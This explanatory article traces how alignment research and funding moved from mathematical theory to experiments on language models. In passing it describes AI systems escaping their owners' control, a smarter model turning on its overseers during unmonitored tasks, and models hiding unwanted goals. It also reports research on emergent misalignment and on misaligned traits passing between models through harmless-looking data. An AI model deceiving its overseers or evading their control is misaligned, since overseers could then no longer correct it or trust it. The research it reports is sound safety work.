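# The shift of alignment funding and researchers from theoretical to empirical work since 2017

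## Theoretical and empirical alignment research, and who pays for them

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. In 2016 the field's largest group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers used mathematics to study idealized agents, which are theoretical decision-makers not tied to any particular hardware or training. By 2025 most paid alignment researchers ran experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People in the field disagree about how large that change was and what caused it.

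Official definitions of alignment don't specify a method. A UK government press release of February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes alignment as the effort of steering advanced AI systems "to reliably act as we intend them to". *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute, the government's research body for advanced AI, adds that people should keep oversight and control of the systems. Both theoretical and empirical work could serve that aim. Funders often use a wider label, "AI safety", which also covers governance and policy, so a grant for AI safety may not have paid for any alignment research.

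### A theoretical example: how sure to be of unchecked mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts with a computer that runs a known program. An observer can still be unsure what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, only news of the coin will help. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the observer may be unsure because they have not worked it out. This second kind of doubt is logical uncertainty, which more thinking would settle without any new observation, because the answer already follows from what the observer knows.

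Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact that a reasoner has not yet worked out. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose φ is true. In logic, any statement implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the law requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit and sensibly gives φ a probability of 10% violates the law. One fix is to apply the law only after someone has proved the implication, but that leaves open what the probability should be until then.

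Garrabrant and colleagues, all at MIRI, treated probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 30% will buy or sell the share at 30 cents. A slow process proves theorems one after another, revealing what more and more of the shares are worth. Roughly, the reasoner must set prices so that no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

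Suppose the reasoner kept pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents as n grew. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sold one share of each statement would pay out 10 cents per share on average and make 20 cents per digit for as long as trading continued. The requirement rules out such prices. If the late digits have no pattern that a quick computation could exploit, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

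The team found an algorithm that meets the requirement, and proved that any reasoner meeting it has many other desirable properties. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and it comes to trust its later beliefs over its present ones. The team acknowledged that the algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently, that it does not decide what to think about, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

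This matters for AI because no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, describes an agent who is certain which mathematical description fits her universe but unsure of most of its consequences. An agent considering changes to its own program has the same problem, since it has to judge what a computation will do before running it.

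Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealized agents, including decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-modification. According to Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, its practitioners hope to understand rigorously what it would mean for any agent to be aligned, to learn which conditions are necessary and which goals are impossible, and eventually to design systems that stay safe when they reason about themselves. Another branch, worst-case theory, seeks methods that would work even if a trained model turned out as badly as its training allows. It often studies ordinary neural networks. In one such project, researchers want to predict a network's outputs in a way that is certifiably at least as accurate as estimating them by running the network on many samples.

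### An empirical example: training a model on human ratings

A language model trained only to predict text will not necessarily do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team tried to correct this in GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time.

The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, many of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's different answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model, rather than a person, scored each answer, and a learning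 algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

In tests on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, the share of answers with made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for a respectful response, but two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. The models also got worse at some standard language tasks, though the team greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary text prediction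 back into the training. The models could still miss a false premise in a question. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the models were trained to match the preferences of the contractors and researchers, which are much narrower than "human values".

Empirical language-model safety consists of experiments on trained language models. It includes training from feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), and evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or conduct. Most of it is also prosaic alignment, meaning research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning. But prosaic alignment can also be theoretical, as when a researcher tries to prove something about today's neural networks without running experiments.

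The theorems about logical induction hold for any reasoner that meets the requirement, including reasoners that nobody has built, but they give no figure for any system in use. The 21% figure comes from a real model on real requests, and extending it to a much more capable system requires further assumptions. Arb Research lists several assumptions behind this style of work, including that models will find it hard to deceive without practice and that tuning for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. Better ratings will only mildly reassure anyone who rejects those assumptions, and another theorem won't reassure anyone who thinks future AI will look nothing like an idealized agent. Many projects combine proofs with experiments, so any count of theorists depends on how those projects are classified.

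### Funders and employers

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its founding partner and main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work on AI safety to 2015. It also funded Arb Research's survey.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Outside evaluators, called recommenders, assess the applications. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve recommenders, including Nate Soares, a co-author of *Logical Induction*.

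The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in small, early-stage projects, often by individuals. It began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that its managers have decided to close it because they think their other work matters more and because its unusual grants caused legal friction with its parent charity. A successor opened in August 2026, according to the date in the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), and also makes small grants to individuals and new organizations.

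The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, ran an early grant competition for research on safe AI. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports awards to 37 teams, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The winners included MIRI and groups at Berkeley and Oxford. The institute has since added fellowships for technical doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and its *2025 Grants* include awards for public outreach.

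AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ alignment researchers and pay them from revenue and investors' money, so these salaries do not appear in philanthropic grant records. Universities employ professors and students, often with outside funding. For example, the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship covers tuition and a stipend for five years, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own alignment team and runs the Alignment Project, a fund whose first 60 grants included some to economists at Yale and MIT. Independent nonprofits such as MIRI also employ researchers and rely largely on donations.

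Adding up what each funder reports would count some money twice, because the same money can pass through several of these funders. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the 2015 competition could appear in both its own total and the Future of Life Institute's, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all support the British government's fund.

### Three meanings of "shift"

People who say that alignment research shifted from theory to experiments may mean that fewer people or less money went into theory, that theory became a smaller share of a larger field, or that particular researchers switched from theory to experiments. Any of these can happen without the others. The figures below are invented and count full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year.

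| | Theorists, year 1 | All researchers, year 1 | Theorists, year 2 | All researchers, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Companies | 0 | 10 | 0 | 360 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 20 | 400 |

Theory's share drops from 40% to 5%, even though the amount of theory is the same in both years and no theorist need have changed jobs. Half of the nonprofit researchers are theorists throughout, and none of the company researchers are. The share falls only because the number of company researchers grows, which statisticians call a composition effect. Someone who didn't count company staff as alignment researchers would get 50% in both years and conclude that there had been no shift.

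If ten of the twenty theorists left to run experiments at the companies and ten new graduates took their places, every number in the table would stay the same, even though half of the original theorists had switched. Finding such moves requires tracing individual careers, and researchers can move in either direction. Paul Christiano, whose 2014 proposal on logical uncertainty Garrabrant and colleagues cite, later worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI. By the time Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT paper, he had left for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for worst-case theory.

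Funding and researcher numbers can also shift by different amounts. Experiments on large models use a lot of computing power, so theory's share of spending could fall while its share of researchers held steady.

### Five proposed explanations

1. Tractability arguments, which hold that alignment or research on it can make progress with existing systems and methods, persuaded funders and researchers to back experiments.
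2. Language models became good enough to be worth studying, and outsiders could get at them, either through API access (paid remote use of a model that stays with the company) or as open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify.
3. AI companies hired large numbers of people to work on their own models, and that work was mostly experimental.
4. Theorists themselves gave up on their programmes, or cut them back, after judging that they had failed or were moving too slowly.
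5. Incentives favoured easier problems, because experiments yield publishable results, jobs and visible progress sooner than work on the hardest questions does.

All five explanations could be true at once, but the evidence for each would differ. Company hiring could account for every number in the invented table even if no theorist changed their mind. If theorists gave up on theory, there should be less theoretical work than before, or known researchers who left it. Dates also matter, because an argument that appeared only after the funding shifted cannot have caused the shift.

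## The case that optimistic arguments moved money and people

Donors and researchers choose projects partly by whether they expect them to work. In 2016, people worried about advanced AI had good reason to doubt that experiments would help, because the systems of the day might have had little in common with later, dangerous ones. A convincing argument that the two would be alike, or that researchers could make progress by gradually improving real models, would change that judgement. It would matter to a funder with a fixed budget and to a machine-learning student who had thought alignment was a branch of mathematical logic. If it convinced enough of them, money and people would move to experiments even if theory had not failed and no company was hiring.

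People often call three different arguments optimistic. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that developers may build advanced AI with methods they already have, so researchers should study those methods. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that alignment looks solvable by testing and improving real models and getting AI to do much of the research. In 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that the danger is small because trained networks are easy to shape. Someone can accept Christiano's argument and still think disaster is likely. Of the three arguments, only Belrose and Pope's would make worst-case theory unnecessary.

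### Christiano: advanced AI may come from today's methods

Christiano set out his case on 19 November 2016, while finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how algorithms learn from data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that replicates human behaviour and is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of building one was above 10%.

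That was enough for him partly because of timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, and AI that arrives soon is more likely to use known methods. If someone gives early arrival a 20% chance, it has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for later arrival, so over 70% of the expected value of their work comes from the early case.

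Christiano also answered the worry that it was too soon to start alignment work. He considered the worst case for starting early, in which every possible design of advanced AI needs its own alignment method. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the one that gets built, work on it has the same chance of being useful, so waiting until the design is known makes each hour of work at most four times as productive. In general, waiting multiplies productivity by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. He thought the real gain was smaller, since the alignment proposals of the time depended little on the details of the AI's design.

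Christiano still thought the risk was serious. He expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, which can maximize a reward that a computer can easily calculate, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system carry out human wishes. He imagined an automated company trained to maximize profit. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, but they would have no ready way to make it represent their interests once such companies became too powerful for their owners and the police to control. Handicapping the systems might help, but anyone who cheated would gain an advantage. He was "pessimistic about human prospects in such a world".

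Christiano thought that nobody knew how to turn the leading alignment proposals into code, and that researchers needed better ideas before they could tell which experiments to run. MIRI partly shared his premise. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with present-day machine learning, and presented a research agenda for that case.

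Christiano's own choices also show how little his argument favours experiments over theory. In *AI alignment topics*, he expected the money he had to give away to go to subjects outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. He eventually ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. He returned to theory when he left for the Alignment Research Center, though he still worked on machine-learning systems.

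In the same 2016 text, Christiano responded to the main objection, which came from some researchers at MIRI. They thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence before anyone built AGI. He replied that a claim of infeasibility has to cover every method anyone might ever invent, and that no existing argument came close to showing this. He added that if the problem was infeasible, people needed strong evidence of it, because AI researchers would probably not change course or coordinate without it. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't give a reason to expect success. Proving infeasibility would also itself be theoretical work.

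### Leike: improve real models, then use them to do the research

In a post of 5 December 2022, Leike gave reasons to expect OpenAI's alignment plan to succeed. The plan was to improve RLHF, use AI to help people judge AI output, and eventually automate alignment research. Leike thought the field had been lucky in how the technology developed. A few years earlier, the likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch in games, which would have learned little about people and pursued only survival or winning. Language models already contain a great deal of knowledge about human preferences, and they don't pursue goals of their own straight out of training.

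He also had results to support his case. When he started work on learning from human preferences, he thought it had a fair chance of failing, but it worked. InstructGPT went better than he had hoped. In another experiment, a model that wrote critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. His team also compared the flaws a model could recognize in its own answers with the flaws it would point out when asked. A large gap would have meant that the model was leaving out flaws it could recognize. The gap was small, though it did not shrink in larger models.

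Leike had once pictured a complete, permanent solution to alignment. He now proposed something more modest, an AI system that could do alignment research faster than people. It could be worse than people at most other things, and it would not need internet access or long-term goals. People would not have to trust it, since they could throw away any work they couldn't check.

The argument then depends on work being easier to check than to do. Leike offered evidence for this from many fields, including academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), and committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike himself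 warned that work designed to fool the reviewer may be much harder to check, which is the case that matters most if the AI doing the research is misaligned.

Leike preferred experiments because they provide feedback. Once researchers have a system that works at all and a way to measure whether each change improves it, they can make steady progress. Conceptual work has no such measure, and alignment researchers disagree about whether any given piece of it is progress. Leike still accepted mathematical theorems as support for a conceptual claim, and he suggested that an automated researcher might one day write papers on embedded agency that specialists would recognize as progress. But he saw no clear way that solving the theoretical problems of the time would make the next generation of models more aligned.

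The same reasoning made worst-case theory a low priority, but not unnecessary. A central problem in that work is how to get a model to report information it has when people can't check the answer. Suppose a model's guesses about which numbers are prime are reliable, but it can't produce evidence for them, and it writes a program that depends on one. Leike would reject the program and accept a slower one. He expected the hardest obstacles to lie elsewhere. But he also wrote that success on today's "easy mode" would not guarantee success later, and that a permanent solution would look very different from current work. Anyone who agrees with him on those two points has a reason to fund some theory now, in case the automated researcher arrives late or can't be trusted.

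*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises the most common objection, that an AI able to do alignment research could also speed up AI research in general and produce dangerous systems before anyone knows how to align them. Leike had admitted this risk in March 2022, noting that the daily work of the two fields is much the same. In December he replied that companies will automate AI research anyway, and that once they do, they can move computing power from building models to aligning them, which is easier than persuading people to stop work that excites them. He thought companies would have an incentive to do this because every developer wants AI that is aligned with it. But a company under pressure from a competitor could just as easily move computing power from aligning models to building them.

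MIRI researchers had a more basic objection, that good alignment research takes the kind of flexible planning that would make an AI dangerous, so any system able to help would already be too risky to run. Leike thought that much weaker systems could help and that experiments would show it. His example was a program that proves theorems, whose output a simple checker can verify. The example works well for formal mathematics, but it doesn't carry over to the many alignment questions that nobody has managed to state formally. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a response to the company's expanded programme of 2023, welcomed the resources but questioned how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

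### Belrose and Pope: trained networks are easy to shape

Belrose published the core of the third argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* in September 2023. Belrose argued that feedback from experiments is at the heart of alignment, and that a pause in AI development would restrict researchers to testing their ideas on models like GPT-4 or weaker. Belrose's joint essay with Pope, *AI is easy to control*, was new when Byrnes replied to it on 1 December 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

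The essay compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't inspect or edit a child's brain and have only example, reward and punishment, yet most people turn out reasonably pro-social. AI developers can read every number in a network. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, calculates how each number affects the result and adjusts all of them directly. Belrose and Pope call this white-box access. Developers also control everything the system perceives, and they can reset it and repeat a test as often as they like. The essay argues that if crude methods work on children, these much better ones should work on AI.

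Belrose and Pope then considered a model that secretly plans to kill people. They argued that gradient descent will repurpose the parts that hold the plan, because those parts do nothing to improve the network's performance. In a related argument elsewhere, Pope said that training should tend to find short circuits, because a short circuit can sit at many depths in a network, while one that runs through every layer fits in only one way. A model that starts from an unrelated goal and works out that it should behave well for now would need a longer chain of steps than one that simply behaves well.

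In the last step of their argument, Belrose and Pope reason that values can't be very complex, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years (quoted in Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*). They conclude that an AI would learn morality early and want to stay moral as it became more powerful, and that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

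If Belrose and Pope are right, training will hardly ever produce the treacherous models that worst-case theory guards against, and ordinary methods will be enough. They called a 1% chance of extinction a risk worth considering, and it might still justify some precautions. But a donor who believed them would have little reason to fund a method whose main advantage is that it works even on treacherous models. Neither Christiano nor Leike gave donors such a strong reason not to fund these methods.

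Samin objected that gradient descent responds to how well a model scores, not why. If a model wants something unrelated to people and understands that it must score well to get it, it will score as well as a model that cares about people, so training won't remove the unwanted goal. MIRI researcher Nate Soares made a similar point in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He wrote that everyone agrees an AI will work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay, which claimed that a network can easily build its decisions on human values, so a system will be aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilization. If true, that would also answer Samin, but good behaviour by today's models can't show whether it is, because both kinds of motive lead to the same behaviour in a weak model.

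Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn more like a brain, objected that the essay treats facts about language models as facts about AI in general. He argued that a brain-like system would keep changing as it thought and acted, so developers might learn little from a test about how it would behave later. He also expected trouble even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people would not use it. Belrose responded that the argument applies to any system whose developers adjust its internals directly, not just to language models, and that developers can let a system keep learning while they test it.

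In the discussion under Byrnes's post, the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Sam Marks focused on the claim that each generation of AI can help control the next. Greenblatt agreed that this works if each generation is aligned and passes that on. It may fail if people only control each generation by monitoring it, because a system smarter than its overseers could turn on them during a task too hard for them to follow. Marks saw reasonable hopes of overcoming this problem but thought nobody could put the risk below 1% without a concrete proposal. Belrose's reply there responded only to Byrnes. The essay makes a fairly good case that today's models are easier to steer than many people feared, but its 1% figure depends on what happens with much smarter systems, where its support is weakest.

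### Who says that an argument changed their work

OpenAI's recruitment in 2023 is the clearest link between any of these arguments and people entering the field. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike described the company's new effort to align superintelligence within four years, using a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. He particularly wanted to recruit machine-learning researchers and engineers who had not worked much on alignment. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, that the team had "a real angle of attack" and would probably succeed.

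That pitch may well have persuaded people. But it came with a job at a leading AI company and access to its models, so someone's decision to join doesn't show whether the pitch, the job or the access attracted them. The recruits he had in mind also came from machine learning, so their arrival would change the mix of researchers in the field without anyone leaving theory.

It is hard to find researchers or donors who say publicly that one of the three texts changed what they worked on or funded. The closest evidence is in the comments under Soares's post. One commenter wrote that career decisions for hundreds of people, including the commenter, depended on thinking clearly through the arguments about threats from AI. Another said that some of Belrose and Pope's points had led acquaintances to rethink their positions and move somewhat towards the pair's views. Neither commenter named anyone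 who had changed jobs or redirected a grant. Belrose and Pope's essay also appeared in late 2023, so it can't explain any earlier change.

The people who made the optimistic arguments give other reasons for their own paths. Leike wrote that he had looked for a complete solution "until the rise of LLMs" (large language models), crediting the models rather than anything he had read. Pope recalls in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* that he came to alignment because he feared the default path would end badly. He enrolled at the university in 2019 to study the subject.

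Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote the fullest account of a funder changing his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks. He changed his view as he got to know researchers in the field and saw how they received *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Argument and conversation can therefore influence a very large donor, but in this case they moved him towards taking the danger seriously. He published his account two months before Christiano's text appeared.

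Karnofsky's later remarks fit better with the view that usable models made the difference. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* summarizes an interview with him about safety work at AI companies and describes alignment research as "now tractable with real model organisms to study". A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can examine it. Optimism can also fade when models misbehave. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, describes researchers who had sounded hopeful a few months earlier but no longer did after a string of security incidents.

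The lack of testimony is only weak evidence against persuasion, since people seldom credit a career or a grant to one essay, and arguments spread through conversation. Leike thanked Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both on the staff of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, for comments on his 2022 post. They therefore knew his argument well, but we can't tell from this whether it changed any grants.

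## The case that usable models and access to them made the difference

Before about 2020, an alignment researcher outside a large AI company could prove theorems, argue from first principles or train small agents in simple games. If they had an idea for making a general-purpose AI more honest, they had no such AI to test it on. Once they could rent or download a capable language model, they could test the idea in days. On this account, experiments multiplied because they had become possible, whether or not researchers had become more hopeful about alignment.

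EleutherAI was a group of volunteers using donated computing power to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. In *Why release a large language model*, the group argued that some important safety research needs large trained models, not small ones that researchers could make themselves, because some abilities only appear at scale. For example, only large models are noticeably good at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers could already download GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but it was about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3.

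### From a waiting list to free downloads

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected outsiders through an API on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Users could test how the model responded to different prompts, but they couldn't inspect its internal workings. Few alignment researchers had access at first. OpenAI's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants, accepted very few, and gave priority to research on fairness and representation.

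OpenAI began charging for its API in October. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap* lists $100 a month for 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) and $400 for 10 million. At $50 per million, 1,000 questions would cost $25 if each question and its answer took 500 tokens. That is cheap for a single experiment, but standard tests can have many thousands of questions, and researchers often add several worked examples before each one, which uses more tokens. Synced (2020) reported fears that the price would shut out startups. EleutherAI could not afford to run GPT-3 on one broad knowledge test, so it copied the scores from another team's paper. By 2022 the largest GPT-3 model cost $60 per million tokens, and OpenAI then cut its prices by about two thirds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*.

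EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, a month after the API opened. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, in early 2022. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), researchers at that time trained large language models and published papers about them but did not release the models. GPT-NeoX-20B could run on two high-end gaming graphics cards or one workstation card, so anyone with a few thousand dollars could run it. Fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples, took much more hardware.

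EleutherAI had also published its training data, which let other researchers compare GPT-J's performance with what it had been trained on. They found that the model was better at an arithmetic problem the more often that problem had appeared in the data, which suggests that it was partly remembering answers. The EleutherAI team expected the same of GPT-3 but couldn't check, because OpenAI had not released that model's training data.

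Arguments about alignment helped to produce some of this access, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. One reason EleutherAI built these models was that it took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up version of existing language models, with no radically new insight behind it. Christiano had argued from a similar premise in 2016. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper also cites work by theorists, including Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, and a report by Christiano and two colleagues on getting models to reveal what they know.

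Meta's Llama models brought open weights closer to the best commercial systems. Meta gave the first ones to approved researchers in February 2023 and released Llama 2 much more widely that July. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combines four tests into one score. The largest Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time. Open models only closed that gap with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. But Llama 2 was already good enough for many experiments. Meta released versions from before and after it was trained on human feedback, so outsiders could study what that training had changed. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest version took up 14 gigabytes and fit on a single gaming graphics card.

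Fine-tuning also became cheaper, partly through a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of changing a large table of model parameters, W, the researcher trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so the researcher trains 320,000 numbers, just over 1% as many.

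Companies also sold fine-tuning through their APIs, which let people without their own hardware change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's 2020 announcement already mentioned fine-tuning. In April 2024 OpenAI's price list, *Language models*, listed training for GPT-3.5 Turbo at $8 per million tokens. Ten passes over a million-token dataset (10,000 examples of 100 tokens each) would have cost $80.

Interpretability was still laborious, because a model's internal activity is a long list of unlabeled numbers. One way to interpret them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize. Training autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power. In 2024 Google DeepMind did this for its small open-weight Gemma 2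 models and released the results for free as Gemma Scope. Outsiders could then look up which features were active during a given answer and turn one up or down to see what changed. Arb Research lists a similar 2025 release by Anthropic of tools for tracing the steps inside a model. It also lists a report in which DeepMind's interpretability team said that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks and that it would give them lower priority.

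### What researchers did with the access

Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, has been a popular subject because anyone who can fine-tune a capable model can study it.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) asked whether a behavioural trait could spread from one model to another through data that seemed harmless. Some of the team worked at Anthropic and others at universities and nonprofits, but most of their experiments used OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning API, which any customer could pay to use.

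Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, that it loved owls, and had this "teacher" write 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical, kept 10,000 sequences, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on them for ten passes. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, the original model picked the owl 12% of the time and the student more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher that had not been given a preference had no such effect.

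The team then fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make a misaligned teacher. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it generated. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8%, even though the team had removed every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment. AI companies often train new models on the output of older ones, so they could pass on a fault that inspecting the data would not reveal.

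Open weights let the team test whether the effect was specific to one company's models. It also appeared in the Qwen and Gemma families, though less consistently, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. Traits generally did not pass between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the numbers did not encode them in a form that every model could learn. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started training from the same initial parameters.

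The team also proved a theorem that helps explain the pattern. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and a small training step moves the teacher's parameters by a vector t. The student then takes a small step towards copying the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. In the simplest case, training minimizes squared error. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs have moved by Jt, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJt. The dot product of the two steps is therefore proportional to t·JᵀJt = |Jt|², which can't be negative. This means the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. The theorem covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so experiments were still needed to show how large the effect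 is.

Other questions about emergent misalignment can only be answered with access to a model's internals. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any harmful fine-tuning. They could partly predict from these recordings how well aligned its answers to those questions would be after the fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar ways on the training data and the test questions, which may help explain why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly.

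*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned two versions of the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, each on both harmful and harmless data. One version had been trained only to predict text, and the other had also been trained to follow instructions. One pair of datasets has 7,049 examples each of bad and good medical advice. The study also compares LoRA with fine-tuning all the parameters, and its subtitle calls the misalignment "method-conditional", meaning it depends on how the model was trained. Customers who fine-tune a model through an API usually can't make that comparison, because the company chooses the method.

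### What outsiders still cannot do

These experiments all start from a finished model. An outsider can fine-tune it to misbehave, but can't check whether misbehaviour develops during a leading company's own training run, because that would require the intermediate versions of the model, the training data and the company's training methods. EleutherAI published saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B from throughout its training. Few developers of leading open models release as much, and Arb Research describes the Chinese companies as mostly releasing weights but keeping their data closed.

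An API gives researchers even less access. Cloud and colleagues could change GPT-4.1 but not see its parameters, and they had to rely on outside reports that it shared a starting point with GPT-4o. A company can also withdraw access. In 2020 OpenAI said it was renting out GPT-3 instead of releasing it partly so that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. It also wanted the revenue and thought few outsiders could afford to run such large models themselves.

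The best open-weight models are now too large for most academic groups to run themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's website. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-NeoX-20B needed 40 gigabytes and fitted on one 48-gigabyte workstation card, while Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 6,000 gigabytes, or 125 such cards. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce that to 32 cards, still more than most academic groups have to spare. Renting the model is cheap by comparison. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fraction of what GPT-3 cost in 2020. But researchers who rent it through an API can't examine its internals, even though its weights are public.

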